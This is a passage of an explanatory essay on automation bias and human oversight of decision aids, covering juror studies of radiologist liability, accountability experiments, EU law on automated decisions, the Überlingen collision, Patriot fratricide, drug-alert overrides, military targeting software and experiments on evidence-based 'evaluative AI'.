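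Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so they can't show whether the system makes doctors safer from lawsuits overall. Participants also rated a short written story alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and have to agree on a verdict. It's unclear whether a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale would change that verdict.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

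Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked for verdicts and included a comparison without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the facts. In the case of the brain bleed, the patient's side won as follows:

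| What jurors heard about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found lost the case far more often than one who had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did six points better than one without AI, but in a sample of this size that difference could be due to chance. Agreeing with wrong advice may therefore not have helped the radiologist much unless jurors also knew the AI's error rate.

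Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that telling them its error rates corrects this impression. Jurors told of a low error rate could also have inferred that the bleed was unusually hard to see, since a system that rarely misses bleeds had missed it too.

Jurors who judge a missed bleed see only a case in which the AI was right. If one flag in 20 marks a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses flags may be right 19 times for every miss, but no patient sues over those 19. A radiologist who expects jurors to blame them for a miss has a reason to report flagged scans as abnormal even when they look normal. If verdicts were all that mattered, a rise in verdicts against the radiologist from 56% to nearly 75% would make dismissing a real bleed about a third worse for the radiologist, which lowers the 20% threshold in the earlier example to about 16%. This caution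 leads to extra scans or treatment that patients don't need. The experiment did not test whether anyone would blame a radiologist for that.

How the radiologist uses the AI also seems to affect blame. In a follow-up by the same team, nearly 300 mock jurors considered the same case of a missed brain bleed, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. One group heard that the AI had flagged the scan before the radiologist looked at it and called it normal, while the other heard about a different workflow. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the workflow affected how liable the radiologist seemed. A hospital may therefore be able to reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an AI by changing the workflow, without changing the AI.

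Studies of mock jurors can't show whether doctors anticipate such verdicts and act on them. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's advice. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. To a doctor with both worries, following the advice and rejecting it would both seem risky, and interviews can't show which worry would affect the decision more.

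Other people's opinions can also have the opposite effect. When relying on a machine looks like weakness, being watched may make people more likely to override it. Almog and colleagues cite two recent experiments by Almog on how people behave when others can see them use AI. In one, some people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even though nobody's opinion affected their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

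### Answerable for what?

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify themselves to someone else. Employers and regulators often try to reduce automation bias by making the operator accountable, but the effect depends on what the operator has to answer for.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would be held accountable for their overall performance, or for one aspect of it, on a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Students accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for responding quickly or for keeping the joystick on target had no such benefit. This makes sense because students could respond fastest by pressing whichever button the aid named, but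 had to check the gauges to be accurate.

Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the more reliable one, but only when they were not held accountable.

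Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998, however, that holding airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it, whatever the researchers had told them. The group's earlier report, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), describes a similar pattern among students and pilots.

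Pilots already answer to passengers, employers and investigators, so an experimenter's instruction may add very little to how accountable they feel. It is also unclear whether feeling accountable made the pilots check their instruments more. Conscientious pilots might both feel more responsible and check more, in which case training pilots to feel responsible would increase checking less than the correlation suggests.

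### Process and outcome

People can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process by which they made it. Suppose a pilot flies through a gap in the weather that then closes. Under outcome accountability, the pilot has to answer for the late arrival or the injured passenger. Under process accountability, the pilot has to show that they checked the forecast, compared the routes and left a way to turn back.

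Holding people accountable for the outcome of a single decision punishes bad luck. For example, a pilot may have to choose between going the long way round and flying through a gap that has a 20% chance of closing. Flying through saves $1,000 if the gap stays open and costs an extra $2,000 if it closes. Over 100 such flights, the pilot can expect 80 successes and 20 failures, for a net saving of $40,000. An airline that investigates only the failures sees $40,000 in losses. A pilot who knows this will go the long way round, even though the risk was worth taking.

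Process accountability should protect a pilot who took a sensible risk and was unlucky. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier research mostly favoured process accountability. In those earlier experiments, people who had to answer for outcomes thought in less complex ways and stuck with failing investments for longer. But the tasks were mostly short and stable, so good methods led fairly reliably to good results.

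Chang and colleagues ran a longer test in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, more than a thousand people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for process had to follow guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Those accountable for accuracy received the same guidelines, but nobody evaluated whether they used them.

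Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led forecasters to share what they knew in a form that helped other people forecast better.

One explanation is that people who are judged on their process can protect themselves by following standard practice, even when circumstances have changed, while people who are judged on results have to find out what works. The tournament's many questions also gave them many chances to do so, and made luck matter much less than it does in a single storm or lawsuit. The tournament therefore supports judging people on a long record of outcomes, but gives no reason to judge them on one bad result.

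The effect of process accountability on automation bias depends on which process the organisation expects. If a hospital asks radiologists to record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's, it encourages independent judgment. If it checks only whether they followed the AI or filled in an override form, they can comply by agreeing with the AI. Malpractice law is also meant to judge process, by whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, but jurors already know that the patient was harmed, which may affect their verdict.

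### Where European law draws the line

European law assigns duties before anything goes wrong, and some depend on whether a system supports a decision or makes it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Explicit consent is one exception, but even then people can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

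A company that produces a score could argue that it doesn't make the decision, because someone else acts on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused someone a loan and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because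 it had not calculated it.

The score in this case predicted whether someone would repay and made no recommendation, but it counted as a decision because of how lenders used it. The same score could count as only decision support if a lender routinely looks at other evidence and often departs from the score. The Court set no percentage for how often a lender must depart from it, so a company that sells scores can't tell from its software alone whether they count as decisions and has to know how its customers use them.

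Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to give people real control over high-risk AI systems. It requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

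These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and the courts, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028.

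The experiments only partly support awareness as a remedy. Training about over-reliance helped Skitka's students reject wrong instructions, but it did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Article 14 also does not address one of the main reasons to agree with a machine, which is to avoid blame for wrongly overruling it. It lets a radiologist reject an AI's finding but does not protect the radiologist from a jury if the AI was right.

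For systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but the students worked as a pair, and each may have assumed the other was checking. Two people working separately might make fewer errors, provided neither knows the other's conclusion.

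## What accidents and working systems show

Under European law, people who oversee high-risk AI should stay ready to override it. Airline pilots on a collision course follow almost the opposite rule. If the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb, they should climb at once, even if a controller has just told them to descend.

### How a collision advisory works

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to estimate where each aircraft is heading, and every second it recalculates how long remains until that aircraft is closest to the one carrying TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, gives the fullest public description of how TCAS was used in an emergency. It examines a collision near the town of Überlingen.

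Above 20,000 feet, the system issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. At this stage the system is only a status display, and pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not change course.

If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows when 35 seconds remain. The manoeuvre is always vertical, and the voice now calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". For a climb, a green arc on the vertical speed instrument marks 1,500 to 2,000 feet a minute, and everything below that turns red.

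If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Better information alone could not replace this coordination, because the right choice for each crew depends on what the other is about to do, which no view of the surrounding traffic can show. If two crews saw each other perfectly but each decided by coin toss whether to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time.

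The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 365 metres a second on a dark night. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height or path by eye until a few seconds before impact.

### The collision at Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet, controlled from a centre in Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the aircraft collided. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him 11 times, but could not get through.

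He noticed the conflict himself just before the resolution advisories.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot responds within about two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
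| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

When the Tupolev crew heard the advisory, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned this and later repeated the second advisory, but did not press the point.

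The BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's choice, without deciding between them. He may have trusted controllers highly, doubted that TCAS gave him authority to disobey them, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. The crew had taken a course on TCAS, but their airline had no simulator to practise in, and neither pilot at the controls had ever received a real resolution advisory.

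Their manuals did not make clear whether to follow the advisory or the controller. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, while another described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment. The BFU considered this a mistake, because a pilot at that moment has no better basis for a decision than the advisory.

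The controller's instruction gave the instructor information that TCAS lacked, but that information was worse. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The controller received no automatic notice of either advisory. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was ahead to their left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

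Following the controller's instruction might have worked if neither crew had followed TCAS. The Boeing had been level at about 36,000 feet, and if it had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. The planes collided because only one crew followed the coordinated TCAS plan. A command that depends on coordination can therefore do harm when only some people follow it.

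The software could reverse its advisories when a crew went the wrong way. It did not do so here because reversal required a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the two aircraft were descending almost together.

### What changed afterwards

The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, now agrees that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. FlightGlobal reports that the international pilots' association similarly advises pilots to always follow the advisory, never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and not assume that an aircraft they can see is the one on the display. Software version 7.1 also made reversals easier in encounters like the one at Überlingen.

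Aircraft makers have automated more of the response. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow them. 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, reports that the A380 and A350 can begin the climb or descent without any action by the pilot. In the four-stage framework, this automates the action stage as fully as the decision stage. Airbus adopted it partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly.

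Automating the response may not ensure compliance in every case. Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*) found in an experiment at Georgia Tech that automatic responses made full compliance more common. But pilots complied for much less of the time when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme helped, and changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

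### How often pilots follow the advisory

The Überlingen report reconstructs one failure to the second. Radar records also include the encounters that ended safely.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe. They examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The share that pilots flew correctly varied with the type of advisory and the scoring method, and was as low as a third. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' federation IFATCA, quotes figures of 38% for advisories followed correctly and 34% for those where pilots manoeuvred the opposite way.

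These figures are alarming, but some of the failures may only reflect how early the pilots' responses were checked. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS calls for a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then accelerates upward at a quarter of g, as training prescribes. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet a minute, so a check at that point could count the pilot as disobedient. The aircraft reaches the required climb rate after about 12 seconds.

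Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for the aircraft's starting speed, the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration. They still found that pilots often flew climb and descend advisories incorrectly, however long the advisories lasted. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

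In the laboratory too, the measured compliance rate depends on how compliance is defined. Pilots in Pritchett and Fleming's experiment complied for an average of 96.6% of the advisory's duration, but they complied throughout in only 68% of runs. Fortune (2015) reported that an earlier Eurocontrol study found about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. That study covered more than 800 flights, none of which ended in an accident. The studies' methods differ too much to show whether compliance has risen or fallen.

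Two other features of the radar data help explain why pilots disobey such a clear command. First, resolution advisories are rare. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,000 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might get one every nine years. Second, in 84% of encounters only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so going the wrong way usually did not conflict with a coordinated plan, though the pilot has no reliable way to know when it will.

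Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots disobeyed advisories, and radar data cannot show the reasons. A pilot who ignores an advisory because the other aircraft is in plain view looks the same on radar as one who panics.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

The Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and can fire on them automatically or with an operator's approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot computers classified two friendly aircraft as missiles, and the batteries shot them down.

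On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to identify it and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

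The board found that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have been saved, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have exposed the mistake.

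On April 2, another misclassification led a Patriot battery to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, describes the episode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot, much as a default takes effect when no one chooses otherwise.

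Hawley argues that the army had given operators a supervisory job without the expertise to do it. Drills taught them the sequence of steps, but not how to recognise a track that made no sense. Adding a person to approve each shot would not have helped much if that person had no independent grounds for refusing.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles (the board counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot engaged), while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

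With so many friendly flights, even a small error rate matters. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An operator could then trust a classifier that was right about 99.99% of friendly aircraft and still find that almost a third of its "missiles" were friends. (The error rate is invented for the example, since the published findings give no such figure.)

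### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Patriot crews trusted a recommendation too much, but hospital software warns doctors so often that they trust its alerts too little. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another medicine or a duplicate prescription. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert.

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts in the studies they reviewed. A later review by Poly and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

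Many of these overrides are sensible. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that hospital staff overrode about 73% of alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. On those figures, staff would accept 27 of every 100 alerts, rightly dismiss 44 and wrongly dismiss 29. The unnecessary alerts may help cause the wrong dismissals, because each one gives doctors a reason to expect that the next will be unnecessary too.

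Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole decline. But whatever the illness, more reminders in a visit leave the clinician less time for each.

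The pilots' record shows that making commands rare is not enough to ensure that people follow them. A pilot may hesitate because the command is unfamiliar, which practice in a simulator could help with. Doctors may dismiss alerts because they see so many, so they need software that issues fewer.

### Targeting support in current wars

Armed forces now use software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to propose targets. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, to support intelligence, targeting and planning in its operational command. A US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time for review.

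Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked each step involving AI. The command had also tried software that recommended weapons and attack plans, but the software often did worse than people. Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one army unit correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven system, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

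How much reviewers check is much more disputed in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

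The *New York Times* reported in April 2025 on another Israeli tool, which gave only an approximate area where a Hamas commander was making phone calls. Israel bombed that area in October 2023 and killed him. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, counted more than 125 civilian deaths. The tool supplied only the location, so people still had to decide whether to strike and how much uncertainty and how many deaths to accept.

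"A human makes the final decision" can describe very different amounts of review. Suppose ten officers each have eight hours to review targets proposed by software. If it proposes 100, an officer can spend 48 minutes on each. If it proposes 10,000, an officer has about 29 seconds for each. The officers have the same authority in both cases, but only the longer review gives them time to look for reasons to reject a target.

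Military statements and press investigations can't establish how often this happens. Officials describe the procedure staff should follow, while journalists rely on a few people who may have seen the worst cases. Outsiders don't have a full record of proposed targets, rejections and errors, so they can't calculate an override rate for targeting as they can for drug alerts.

### When a single command is the better help

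Collision avoidance systems and the Patriot missile system both gave people little time to respond to a single classification or command. Time pressure alone therefore can't explain why obeying the system is the right rule for pilots but was the wrong one for Patriot crews, and the two cases differed in other conditions.

| | Collision advisory | Patriot in 2003 | Drug alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 35 seconds | About a minute | Usually minutes or longer |
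| Cost of following a false warning | A short climb or descent | The death of a friendly crew | A delayed or less suitable drug |
| Need for coordination | With the other aircraft | With friendly aircraft and other units | Usually little |
| Information outside the system | Rarely useful in time | The wider picture of the airspace | The patient's history and earlier treatment |

A needless climb wastes a little fuel and spills some coffee, so a pilot should follow an advisory to climb even when it is probably unnecessary. If wrongly shooting down an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, an operator should fire only when the track is more likely than not to be a missile. A system that is reliable enough for the pilot could therefore be far too unreliable for the operator.

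The need to coordinate strengthens the case for a command only if the command covers everyone it affects. TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft. The Patriot battery also needed to coordinate with friendly aircraft, but much of that coordination was missing from the picture on which the system based its recommendation. A working radio link would help such a crew more than firmer advice.

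The operator's private information helps only if it is good and arrives in time. A doctor may know that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. The instructor in the Tupolev also had information that the system lacked, but it came from a controller whose own information was 12 seconds old.

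## Experiments comparing AI recommendations with AI evidence

Collision advisories and drug alerts give the operator a conclusion. Software could instead lay out the evidence for and against each option and let the operator draw the conclusion. Most tests of this idea come from research on explainable AI, which studies how to show people why a system produced its output. Researchers had hoped that a doctor who saw the reasons behind a recommendation would know when to reject it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments in which explanations often didn't help people do this, partly because people paid little attention to them.

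### Committing to an answer first

An earlier remedy, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one version, participants gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

Miller reports that cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, mainly because participants rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations. But their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they liked the cognitive forcing versions least. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the dislike to the mental effort involved.

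People can reject more wrong advice without doing better overall if they also reject more correct advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion relied less on it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Radiologists may be reluctant to reverse a finding they have already recorded.

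### Evidence without a verdict

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. He proposes an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the person picks a hypothesis to consider and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system can rule out unlikely hypotheses, but it doesn't recommend any of the rest.

In his example, a mark on a patient's skin could be any of seven conditions, and the system highlights three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. An ordinary explained recommendation would give reasons for the AI's choice and against the alternatives, which is little help if the doctor suspects one of the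 alternatives is correct.

Miller bases the design on research showing that experts tend to form a likely explanation quickly and then look for facts that fit or contradict it. He cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

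Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. By his comparison, evaluative AI also doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters, so the doctor still has to decide how likely melanoma must be before it is worth cutting out the mark.

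Miller asked an audience of over 100 people whether they would prefer an adviser who announces an answer or one who criticises their proposals, and only three chose the first. The helicopter pilots who preferred a recommended route had used the alternatives, so the audience's answer may be weak evidence of what people want when they have work to do.

### How the weight of evidence works

Le and colleagues built a working version of evaluative AI using a measure called the weight of evidence. It compares how common a feature is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

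weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature, if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a house belongs in the low, medium or high price group, each containing a third of all houses. The house is new but in a poor location. The shares below are invented.

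| Price group | Share that are new | Share in a poor location | Weight of "new" | Weight of "poor location" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | −1.5 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| High | 60% | 10% | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

Among high-priced houses, 60% are new, three times the 20% share among the others. The weight for a new house is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. Before the buyer knows anything about the house, the odds of a high price are 1 to 2. Learning that the house is new triples them to 3 to 2, a 60% chance. The poor location then cuts the odds to a quarter of that, which gives it a weight of −1.4.

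A recommendation system would output "medium", because that group has the highest total. A buyer who sees all three rows also learns that one feature of the house is strong evidence for a high price and another is strong evidence against it, and that "medium" comes out ahead mainly because there is little evidence against it. If the two features are independent within each group, the chance of a medium price is only 45%.

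The buyer can also correct the evidence. If they know that the city is about to build a railway station nearby, they can discount the −1.4 for location. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by how important the person thinks the feature is. In their example, a doctor assigns zero importance to hair on the skin, which affects the computer's analysis of an image but has nothing to do with cancer.

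### House prices with an AI that was wrong half the time

Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge the price category of 12 real houses from six features, such as age and location. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three price categories but no answer. The AI was right about six houses and wrong about the other six, and participants did not know which.

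| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The evaluative group did significantly better than the other two, but the differences were small. Someone who claimed 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

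People who saw the AI's evidence but not the answer it supported were the most likely to disagree with the AI when it was right. In a smaller experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices, and those in this condition often relied on their own knowledge of houses. They seem to have struggled to use evidence without knowing which answer it supported.

AI evidence can also mislead people as much as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and much of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the true price was high. Hiding the AI's recommendation did not prevent this error because the evidence came from the same mistaken model.

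Testing with an AI that is wrong half the time also favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Compared with showing a recommendation, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong answers by 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right answers by 7 points. If the AI were right on 50 of 100 houses, showing the evidence would prevent up to 10 errors and add about 3. If it were right on 90, showing the evidence would prevent up to 2 errors and add about 6. The gains and losses balance when the AI is right about 76% of the time.

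This calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way, which they might not. It also assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong answer then chooses the right one, which favors the evaluative design.

### A test that found no improvement

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The AI used in the experiment was right about 15 cases out of 20.

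| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Its estimated probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. All three groups that could see evidence took significantly longer than the groups without it, but they did not report working harder.

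Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 63% opened the evidence on both sides every time. The rest skipped at least some of it, as Miller had feared. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% in the evaluative group and 66% of those who saw only a probability. Kornowicz suggests that participants with AI may have left some of the thinking to it. They may also have had something else to write about.

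Kornowicz's result is less of a contradiction than it appears. The AI was 75% accurate, which is close to the level at which showing evidence would make no difference, judging by the house-price figures. There were also only two possible answers, so any evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one. Comparing evidence across hypotheses can add more when there are at least three.

### Equal accuracy but different mistakes

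People can make the same number of errors with two forms of support and still take different risks. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles designed to resemble a forensic investigation. Each puzzle had 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI's output came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for it to be right 70% of the time.

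Some participants had no AI. Others saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. An evaluative group could explore evidence but saw no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People in the evaluative group averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

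The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true from false from their readiness to say "yes". If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then:

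c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A lower c means the person says "yes" on weaker evidence, much as they would with a lower decision threshold. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives. It was 0.09 lower in the evaluative group, a difference that could be due to chance.

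Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones would accept about 63% and 17% if c fell by 0.34 and their ability stayed the same. An investigator who changed in this way would catch more culprits and accuse more innocent people.

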